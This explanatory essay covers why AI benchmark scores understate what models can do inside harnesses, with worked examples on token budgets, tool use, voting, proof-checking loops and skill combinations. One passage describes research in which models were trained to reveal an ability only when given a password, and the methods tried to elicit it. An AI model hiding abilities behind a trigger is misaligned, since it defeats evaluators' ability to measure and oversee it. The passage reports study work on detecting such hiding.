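# Why testing AI models in isolation can miss abilities that depend on how they are used

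## What does testing a model on its own measure, and what does it leave out?

Developers and independent testers measure an AI model by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. They usually publish the result as a single number. But users seldom use the model the way the testers did. They connect it to search engines, code editors and company files, let it work for hours, run several copies at once, and keep finding uses its developer never had in mind. Under those conditions, a model can sometimes do things it failed at in the test, and sometimes it does worse. This matters to companies choosing between models, and even more to developers and governments, who use test results to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

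### One task through the loop

The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text or images and returns output. On its own, it cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The *harness* is the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and controls what information carries over between calls. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold". A model and a harness together make an *agent*.

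*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", referring to the text file that introduces a software project. The harness puts that sentence at the end of a much longer prompt, which also contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, rules about which folders the model may change, and the name of the current folder. Software then splits the prompt into *tokens*, the numbered words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the model replies with new tokens.

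In Bolin's example, the reply is a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. Nothing happens on the user's computer until the harness runs the command. The harness then adds the printed text to the prompt and calls the model again with everything so far. The model doesn't have the README's text until this call. It may now request a command that edits the file, which the harness also runs, adding the result to the prompt. The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

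*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, points out that the harness has to check and run the actions a model proposes, and sometimes reject or repair them. The survey lists six jobs for a harness: turning raw signals such as screenshots and error logs into something the model can read, choosing what goes into each prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and history, and checking the work against tests and permissions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a shorter, formal definition of a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one executes its actions and updates the record, and one ends the run.

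The prompt grows with every pass because the harness resends the history each time. A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can hold. When a Codex conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit details. Repeated passes cost money and could go on for a very long time, so testers set a *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the harness stops it. This is one way to limit *test-time compute*, the computing used while the model works on a task rather than during its training.

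### What lies behind a "model score"

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. In Terminal-Bench, for instance, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and test programs check the outcome. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a Terminal-Bench score is the percentage of problems that a given model solved with a specific agent program. Terminal-Bench's maintainers name both when they report results, as in "Fable 5 in Claude Code". Fable 5 is a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming.

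Plain question-and-answer tests also have a harness, though a simple one. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, sets the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output, the method for extracting an answer and, for models without a reasoning mode, a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The company's tests of office work need a more complex harness. In one, AA-Briefcase, the agent can run code and take up to 500 turns, but it has no internet connection, cannot ask anyone a question, and starts every task without the files it handed in for earlier ones.

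Tests like these are, to varying degrees, *component tests*, which examine one part alone, such as a model in a minimal harness, or one skill at a time. Even in a minimal harness, a model depends on other software. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had finished the game Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, without the maps and navigation aids that the company's earlier models had needed, but software still had to capture the screen and press the buttons.

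The result depends just as much on the budget. The top score on Artificial Analysis's combined index in November 2026 was 65. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model earned this score at its highest effort setting, with an average of 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task. It wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of about 73 million for comparable models. It read about a hundred tokens for every one it wrote, as expected in a loop that keeps sending the history back. A user who will spend only a dollar per task would not be running the configuration that scored 65.

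Readers can easily get a test's token budget wrong, since developers themselves do. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical document that accompanies the model's release, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in its description of one test.

Safety software also affects the score. Anthropic released the same network as Fable 5 and as Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards removed. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. R&D World (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5, and attributes the difference to these handovers.

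### The score as a lower bound

Let S(M, h, b) be the score of model M in harness h at budget b, on a fixed set of tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses B(M, H) for nearly the same quantity. The budget has a separate letter here because a user can change the budget without changing the software. For example, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark of that name, reports a score of 82% for Claude Mythos Preview in the Terminus-2 harness with a million tokens per task, so S(Mythos Preview, Terminus-2, 1M tokens) = 82%.

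A test reports one such value, S(M, h₀, b₀), where h₀ and b₀ are the harness and budget that the tester picked. A user has a set of options U, which contains every pair of harness and budget that this user can find and afford. The user's *effective capability* with the model is the best score in the set:

E(M, U) = max S(M, h, b), over all pairs (h, b) in U.

Suppose the tested pair (h₀, b₀) belongs to U. The maximum of a set is at least as large as every value in it, so

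E(M, U) ≥ S(M, h₀, b₀).

The reported score is then a lower bound on what this user can get from the model on those tasks. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the reported score and the best score this user could get. One setup that scores higher is enough to show that a gap exists. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, in a standardized harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. For anyone who can use both harnesses, the elicitation gap for the SEAL score is at least 9.5 points. It may well be larger, since nobody has tried every harness.

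The maximum is taken over all available budgets, and the largest budget does not always give the best result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports in a corrected passage that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

The bound fails when the tested setup is not in U, and a person's effective capability can then fall below the published figure. For example, someone who reads that Mythos 5 scored 88.0 may not have access to it. Access to Mythos was still restricted in the next version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers Fable to everyone, but organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Price can also prevent people from using the tested setup.

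The inequality concerns true average scores, but a tester can only estimate these from a limited number of runs, so a lucky run can make the reported score too high. *Position* (2026), an essay on coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs by the company AI21, which found that random seeds and the computing resources allotted to each task changed the pass rate even when the model and harness stayed the same.

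Even when the condition holds, the inequality leaves most practical questions open. It doesn't show how large the gap is, and the gap could be zero. It also doesn't show that a typical user will find the better setup, because effective capability concerns what a user *can* find, and the search takes skill and time. Finally, it applies to only one set of tasks. Guo and colleagues observe that many traditional benchmarks fix the input, score the output once, and have no environment that changes in response to the model's actions. A lower bound on such tasks therefore doesn't carry over to a week of office work.

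### Where a gap comes from

Some of the gap comes from the harness and its tools. A model without a calculator has to produce the digits of a long multiplication itself, one token after another. With a calculator tool, the same model only has to write the request correctly, which is much easier.

A model can perform better in use than in testing because it has a larger token budget, even if the software is the same. With more tokens, it can make a second attempt or check the first for errors. Testers can plot the score against the token budget to get a *capability curve*, and the usual single score is one point on that curve.

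New combinations of skills are harder to account for because they change the tasks, not just h or b. Suppose a model scores 90% on tests of writing programs and 90% on tests of reading error reports. If successes on the two were independent, the model would succeed 81% of the time at a job that needed both. But a model that can read the errors from its own program can also correct the program, and may then do better than 81%, or even better than 90%. The two separate scores are not enough to determine how well it will do, and the inequality above doesn't help because it holds only for tasks included in the test.

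In statistics, an *interaction effect* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Models and harnesses interact in this way. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compared many pairings of models and harnesses, found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. When that happens, which model is better depends on the harness.

In practice these causes are hard to separate. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) kept the model and tools the same and changed a single instruction, telling an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. Mean scores rose on two sets of games, one of them the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. But the agent also used more tokens, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of better use of information from that of extra computing.

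### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, harness design or further training. The examples in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticize one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also notes that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so U differs widely too. Ordinary customers also do elicitation, though they don't call it that. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises people who are unsure which effort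 level to choose, or whose model stops before the work is done.

If a model completes a task in some harness, it can do that task in at least one setup, even if it fails in later tests. Proving that it cannot do the task would require showing that it fails with every combination of prompt, harness and budget, and nobody can try them all. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and that users of a widely released model will try many approaches. Starace notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) that METR treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds.

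*The Elicitation Game* shows how a test can miss an ability that a model is known to have. Researchers trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. Further training worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt, or writing the opening words of the model's answer for it, worked fairly well. Directly altering the network's internal activity did not work well. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities.

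Sometimes a test prompt never reaches the model being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about Fable 5, describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate the model because its safeguards refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the handover rate was 100%, so a low score there would be very weak evidence about the network behind Fable 5.

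Successes need careful interpretation too, because they show what the model and harness can do together. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the harness performed every critical step and the models only filled in templates. All the models tied, but differences appeared once they had to do the work themselves. Failures still provide some evidence. If skilled people have tried hard in many different ways without success, the ability is probably absent or at least difficult to elicit. The strength of that evidence depends on how their effort compares with what real users will put in.

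Military analysts have long had a similar problem. One way to compare two armies is to count their tanks, guns and aircraft, weighting each weapon by its rated quality. This is a component test. It leaves out *force employment*, the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an army uses its weapons and people. *Doctrine* means an army's shared and taught ideas about how to fight with what it has. Two armies with the same equipment would get the same rating even if they fought very differently.

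## How can a system do what the model inside it cannot?

A harness doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It can only store text, call the model again, compare answers and run ordinary programs. But a model that fails at a job in one call may still be able to do each small part of it, and a harness can combine those parts.

### Memory and exact tools

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call. Schuurmans (2023) pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model, if it always gives the same output for the same input, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It cannot check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of states for counting the open ones. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B,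 a Google model, to an external read-write memory. With this memory and no change to its weights, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a practical version for long documents. Their harness stores the document as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt, and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that splits the text and calls further models on the pieces. One test, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 questions that each require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a document of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. In the harness it scored 58.0, and 76.0 when the calls could launch further calls of their own, three levels deep. The document fitted easily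 into GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so GPT-5's low score was not due to lack of room. Storing the text outside the prompt did not help on every test. On the simpler OOLONG questions, a version of the harness that could not make further calls scored 36, against 44 for GPT-5 alone.

Tools such as a code interpreter take over work that a model does slowly or unreliably. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved that an interpreter widens the range of solutions a model can reach. Their proof uses a function whose outputs look like random strings of m bits. A model with the interpreter only has to write a call to the function, while a model without it has to guess the output and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, about one in a million for m = 20. Most real functions are less opaque, and a model could in principle work through one in words, so Lin and Xu also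 argue from length. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but checking them one by one in prose takes millions of steps and soon exceeds any token limit.

A model with an interpreter can produce solutions to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that it could not reliably write out itself. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, collapsed on this puzzle as the number of disks grew, even when the prompt spelled out the algorithm. A short reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), instead asked several models for a program that prints the moves. In preliminary tests with 15 disks,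 which need 32,767 moves, the models wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens.

### From edges to paths

Search is a purer example, since the model's part in it can be almost trivial. A *directed graph* is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). Suppose a model can tell only whether there is an edge from one given node to another. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put such a model inside a breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. The system can then decide whether a path of any length leads from one node to another.

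A graph has five nodes, A to E, and the edges A→B, A→C, C→D, D→B and D→E. The task is to find out whether a path leads from A to E. When asked directly about A and E, the model answers "no", which is correct because no single edge joins them. The harness keeps a list of the nodes it has reached, which starts with only A, and a *frontier* of the nodes it reached in the latest round. In each round, it asks the model about every possible edge from a frontier node to a node not yet on the list.

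| Round | Frontier | Questions | Answers | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B? A→C? A→D? A→E? | yes, yes, no, no | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B→D? B→E? C→D? C→E? | no, no, yes, no | D |
| 3 | D | D→E? | yes | E |

After nine questions E is on the list, so a path exists. The harness skips D→B because it has already reached B. If C→D were missing, all four answers in the second round would be "no" and the frontier would be empty. The harness would then stop after eight questions and correctly return "no path", even though the edge D→E remains. For a graph with N nodes, the search needs at most N² questions and memory proportional to N.

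### What a single pass cannot do

Gai and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture holds, a broad class of models cannot find the answer without the harness by reading the whole graph at once when the graph is large. In the proof, they sort problems into three classes by the kind of computation they need.

AC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input, but only polynomially. Looking up one edge in a table is in AC⁰. TC⁰ also allows gates that test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on, which makes counting easy. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, also has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce anything it computes in one pass.

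NL is defined by memory instead of depth. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with only enough memory for a few positions in the input, if it may guess and happens to guess right. One example is deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. The machine repeatedly guesses which edge to follow, and remembers only its current node and the number of steps so far. This is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because an AC⁰ circuit can translate any other NL problem into a question about paths. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, but nobody has proved it.

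Assuming that NL is not contained in TC⁰, the theorem has two parts:

- Checking one edge is in AC⁰, and a breadth-first search that can ask about edges decides in polynomial time whether a path exists.
- No model of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide this correctly for all graphs in one pass, even if it first writes up to c·log₂(n + 1) tokens of working, where n is the length of the input and c is any fixed number.

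The second part follows by contradiction. If a model of this kind could find paths without any written working, a TC⁰ circuit could too. Combined with the translations, that circuit could solve every problem in NL, which contradicts the assumption. A little written working doesn't help, because there are few possible short texts. Ten tokens from a two-symbol alphabet give only 1,024, and for working of logarithmic length the number grows only polynomially with n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel with just two more layers.

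The theorem is about solving graphs of every size, so a model may still solve the five-node example in one pass. It also doesn't apply to models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. These models can carry out a search in their own text, if they do it reliably and are allowed enough tokens. Gai and colleagues show the effect of writing out steps. They trained small models on arithmetic problems of 20 operations, having them write out the first L steps before answering. Accuracy jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and from L = 19 on, the model alone did as well as it did in a harness that checked each step.

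### Training a model on the harness's work

If a harness gets good results, developers can record its runs and train the model to imitate them. Gai and colleagues tried this with very small transformers, which had about 0.68 million parameters, or weights. One task was to write valid strings of 64 brackets, using four kinds of bracket. Another was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, played on a five-by-five grid. Each task also had a shifted test. In the bracket test, the rare kinds became common, and in the Sokoban test, the puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

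For both tasks, they used a backtracking harness, which estimates the model's chance of finishing successfully from the current point and tends to undo steps that lower it. For Sokoban, they also used A* search, which keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising one first. The model picked two moves to consider in each position. The A* harness solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of shifted ones.

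The researchers then trained models of the same size on written records of these runs. Models trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a harness, while those that started from the original stayed close to its level, well below its level with the harness. Neither longer training nor twenty times as many records closed the gap. Larger models did better. With the backtracking harness on Sokoban, the largest overtook the system they had learned from, and with A* the gap shrank from 65 points to 13.

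These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and a five-by-five puzzle has a fixed size. Larger networks are also often easier to train, so a small one may fail to learn a procedure that it could represent.

The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The harness arranged calls in a tree. At the bottom, the model wrote independent solutions, and at each level above, it read a few of them and wrote a new one. The model solved about 31% of the 500 test problems alone and 43.6% in the largest tree, which used 85 calls per problem. A model of the same size trained on the records leveled off near 36%. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A model with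 4 billion parameters closed the gap after the same kind of training, but this doesn't show whether larger models absorb such gains in everyday use.

Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve the results of QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write proofs. A tree of 40 calls did, but it produced about 1.4 million tokens per problem.

### A million steps without an error

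Long tasks are also hard because small errors accumulate. The Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.998. The chance of getting them all right is 0.998 to the power 1,048,575, or about 10⁻⁹¹². On average, the first error comes after about 500 moves.

The harness can split the task so that each call makes a single move, and query the model for each move several times. It counts identical answers as votes and accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. In a simplified case, each vote is independent and goes either to the right answer, with probability p, or to a single wrong one, with probability 1 − p.

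Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong decision. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

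P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.998, (1 − p)/p is about 0.002, so each one-vote increase in the lead makes a wrong decision about 500 times less likely.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 2 in a thousand | about 10⁻⁹¹² |
| 2 | 4 in a million | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8 in a billion | 99.2% |
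| 4 | 1.6 in 100 billion | 99.998% |

Voting this way takes surprisingly few calls. The first three votes nearly always agree, so k = 3 needs about 3.01 votes per step on average, or 3.2 million calls in all. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting helps only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, the formula gives a 23% chance that the step is correct, so voting makes it less reliable than a single call.

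*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) ran the 20-disk task this way with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The harness passed that position to the next step, so no call had to read the long history. It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. With k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

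### When votes repeat the same mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step is about equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. If the model always failed on the same steps, an error rate of two in a thousand would have produced about 20 repeats, so the test rules out a strong tendency to repeat errors. But it could easily miss a few steps in a million that the model always gets wrong.

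The full run contained at least one such step, step 10,241, which took 18 votes. In two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and chose the same illegal move. It described the resulting position differently each time, so the harness counted the answers as separate candidates, and the right answer eventually pulled ahead. If each vote on that step had had a 40% chance of being right, and all the wrong votes had gone to a single answer, the chance of a perfect run would have dropped from 99% to about 23%, while the average error rate over a million steps would have looked the same.

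A standard formula shows how shared errors weaken a vote. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation ρ, the voters are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which are equivalent to about 2.6 independent attempts. Telling the voters to use different strategies, which should make their errors less alike, did not fix the problem in that study.

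Asking one model the same question many times and taking a vote has a similar limit, because the vote picks the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, sampled up to 30 answers per question from each of 13 open-weight models. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 answers was right for 54.4% of the problems. Voting recovered almost none of that difference.

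Using different models doesn't completely solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Voting works best when errors are rare and scattered, as most were in the Hanoi run, and it can't correct an error that most of the models share.

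### Checking and retrying

A check can rescue a right answer that would lose a vote, and it can also direct the next attempt. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness around this idea for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students that demands complete proofs. The same model wrote the proofs and checked them, under different instructions:

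1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. In a separate call, it acts as a grader and goes through the solution step by step. It lists every *critical error*, which breaks the argument, and every *justification gap*, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete.
3. An optional further call removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
4. The model revises the solution in light of the list, and the grading starts again.
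5. The harness accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep coming back.

The harness solved five of the six 2025 contest problems with each of three leading models from that year. As a baseline, Huang and Yang used results from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions and pick the best one for human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6%, and Grok-4 21.4%.

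The 32 attempts didn't have the same compute budget as a loop that may run many times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking. Huang and Yang observed that Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and the review gave it another allowance. They also had no measurements of how often the grader was right, only their impression that it seldom missed critical errors.

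The better evidence comes from a contest held after the harness's code was published. MathArena ran the harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The harness raised the model's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among the 434 human participants.

The loop failed with all three models on the sixth Olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt rested on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid. This kind of loop needs a model that sometimes finds the right idea and can usually recognize a bad argument.

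### Who supplies the ability?

The ability in all these cases could be credited to whoever designed the harness, and for the graph example this is hard to deny. Breadth-first search comes from a textbook, and a lookup table could replace the model without any loss. Plain A* search would also solve the small Sokoban puzzles without a model. The model's choice of moves only made the search records about 36% shorter. In some of the backtracking runs, the check for whether a Sokoban position was still solvable was itself a breadth-first search.

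The Hanoi result is open to the same objection, because every prompt contained the strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. Meyerson and colleagues included it deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to find one. Their experiment shows that a small model can execute a known procedure for a million steps, but not that the model could have worked out the procedure for a task nobody had solved.

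Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) give an extreme case in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They proved that even an untrained network with random weights can run any algorithm if software feeds its output back to it in the right way. They trained separate networks to translate symbols into inputs for the untrained one and to translate its outputs back, until it carried out all 1,857 rules of a small universal computer. They conclude that training doesn't add computing power but makes a model easier to program, so that ordinary language is enough. With the untrained network, the user would have to supply the whole program. If an ability counted whenever some harness could produce it, every sufficiently large network would have every computable ability, even if it had learned nothing. Effective capability therefore counts only what a given user can find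 and afford.

For more ordinary systems, researchers can remove one part and measure the effect. *UserHarness* (2026) did this on tests of whether a system can work out what people believe. The harness's rules scored 75.6% without a model. Adding a model raised the score far above that, by amounts that varied greatly between benchmarks. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) used a model to estimate the physical properties of a battery by running simulations and adjusting its guesses. In the full harness, a model with 7 billion parameters had an average error of 30.08%, and one with 32 billion had 3.33%. When the researchers removed the larger model's memory of earlier rounds, its error rose to 32.94%. With only eight test cases, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is an interaction effect. The error was low only when the larger model had the memory, so neither part can be credited with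 a fixed share of the result.

Software engineering scores are a plainer sign that the model matters. Guo and colleagues list a score of 49.0% for SWE-agent with tools using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73.2% for the same harness using the later Claude Opus 4.

The designer may also be a model. In *Recursive Language Models*, people wrote the general loop, but GPT-5 wrote the code that divided up each document. Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini break up multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers itself and vote on how to do so. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) has one model revise the harness of another. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested on tasks in the programming language Go, harness revisions by a 20-billion-parameter model produced about the same gains as those by the much stronger Claude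 Sonnet 4.6. This result covers only one combination of model and language, and the designer still had to be able to follow instructions and write working edits.

Someone who has the whole system can use its abilities whether they come from the model or the harness. Once a harness is public, anyone who can download it and pay for the model calls benefits from its designer's skill. But knowing what each part contributes helps predict what else the system can do. The Hanoi prompt contains a method for one puzzle, so its success carries over only to tasks whose steps somebody already knows. Huang and Yang's instructions describe how to write and check a proof, and contain no solution to any particular problem. Their first runs included hints for two of the six problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. The harness still solved both without the hints, but it needed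 more computing.

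## What happens when known skills are combined in new ways?

Huang and Yang's harness used one model both to write proofs and to find faults in them, and this combination solved far more problems than proof-writing alone. Testers usually measure skills one at a time, but separate scores don't show what a model can do with several skills at once, because skills can help or hinder each other. There are also too many combinations to test them all.

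### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model has 100 skills and a task can call for any five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

Testing each set of five skills once would take about 2.4 years at one test per second. Order can matter too, and five skills can be ordered in 120 ways, which brings the total to about nine billion sequences.

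A tester can estimate the average success rate from a few hundred randomly chosen combinations of skills. But a sample of 300 has about a 4-in-a-million chance of including any particular combination, so it would almost certainly miss a single one that works unusually well.

A list of 100 skills gives about 75 million sets of five, and a training set could include an example of each, so a model might have trained on them all. This becomes impossible with 10,000 skills, which give about 416 trillion sets of four, while RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has at most about 50 billion sentences. A model that can handle even a tenth of those sets must have learned to combine skills in ways that were not in its training data.

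### What the separate scores predict

Suppose a model reads the right figure off a chart 80% of the time and calculates percentages correctly 90% of the time. If the two skills succeed or fail independently, the model should complete 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of new tasks that need both. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) used this product as the expected score for linked pairs of school mathematics problems, where the answer to the first was a number in the second. Most models scored below it, especially the smaller and cheaper ones.

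A model's score on tasks that combine two skills can differ from the product of its scores on each skill, even if each skill works as well as before. For example, if a model misreads 20 charts and gets 10 calculations wrong in 100 tasks that need both skills, multiplying its success rates predicts 72 successes. The model completes 80 tasks if all 10 wrong calculations involve misread charts, but only 70 if none do.

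| Combined score | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | Combining the skills makes at least one of them less reliable. The model may lose track of the figure it read, for example. |
| 70% to 72% | The skills tend to fail on different tasks, or the combination does slight harm. |
| 72% | There is no sign that the skills affect each other. |
| 72% to 80% | The skills tend to fail on the same hard tasks, or one helps the other a little. |
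| Above 80% | One skill repairs failures of the other. An absurd percentage may send the model back to the chart. |

This reading assumes that the charts and calculations are as hard in the combined task as in the separate tests. It also requires many tasks, because with 100 the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points and a tester could not tell 72% from 76%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,000 tasks.

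### Why larger models might combine more skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to explain why combinations of skills seem to appear in larger models almost as soon as the skills themselves. In their theory, understanding any short text requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list. For example, to understand a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal count a model as understanding a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it.

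The theory starts from *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's measured error in predicting the next word falls as the model and its training data grow. Some of that error is unavoidable, because a sentence can continue in many ways. The rest roughly halves when the model and its data both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that wrong answers to the questions fall at the same rate.

If a model misunderstands 10% of texts, and each text draws its k skills at random, the failures cannot be concentrated in a large share of the skills. Arora and Goyal prove a limit on how unreliable most skills can be. Suppose the model and its data then grow tenfold, so that it misunderstands only 5% of texts, and the texts are joined at random into pairs. At most 10% of the joined texts contain a misunderstanding, and each joined text uses k random pairs of skills, so the limit that applied to single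 skills now applies to pairs. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four.

The proof gives a minimum, so real models may do better. But it covers only texts like those in training, and it does not define what combining skills involves, so it gives little reason to expect that a model that understands such texts can also carry out a long calculation.

### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the counting argument into a test. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. A program draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences that use all k skills. In one example, the model had to write two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore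 Q". The researchers took the test themselves with k = 4 and needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

An answer can earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Models had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. The table gives the percentage of combinations that earned full marks.

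| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
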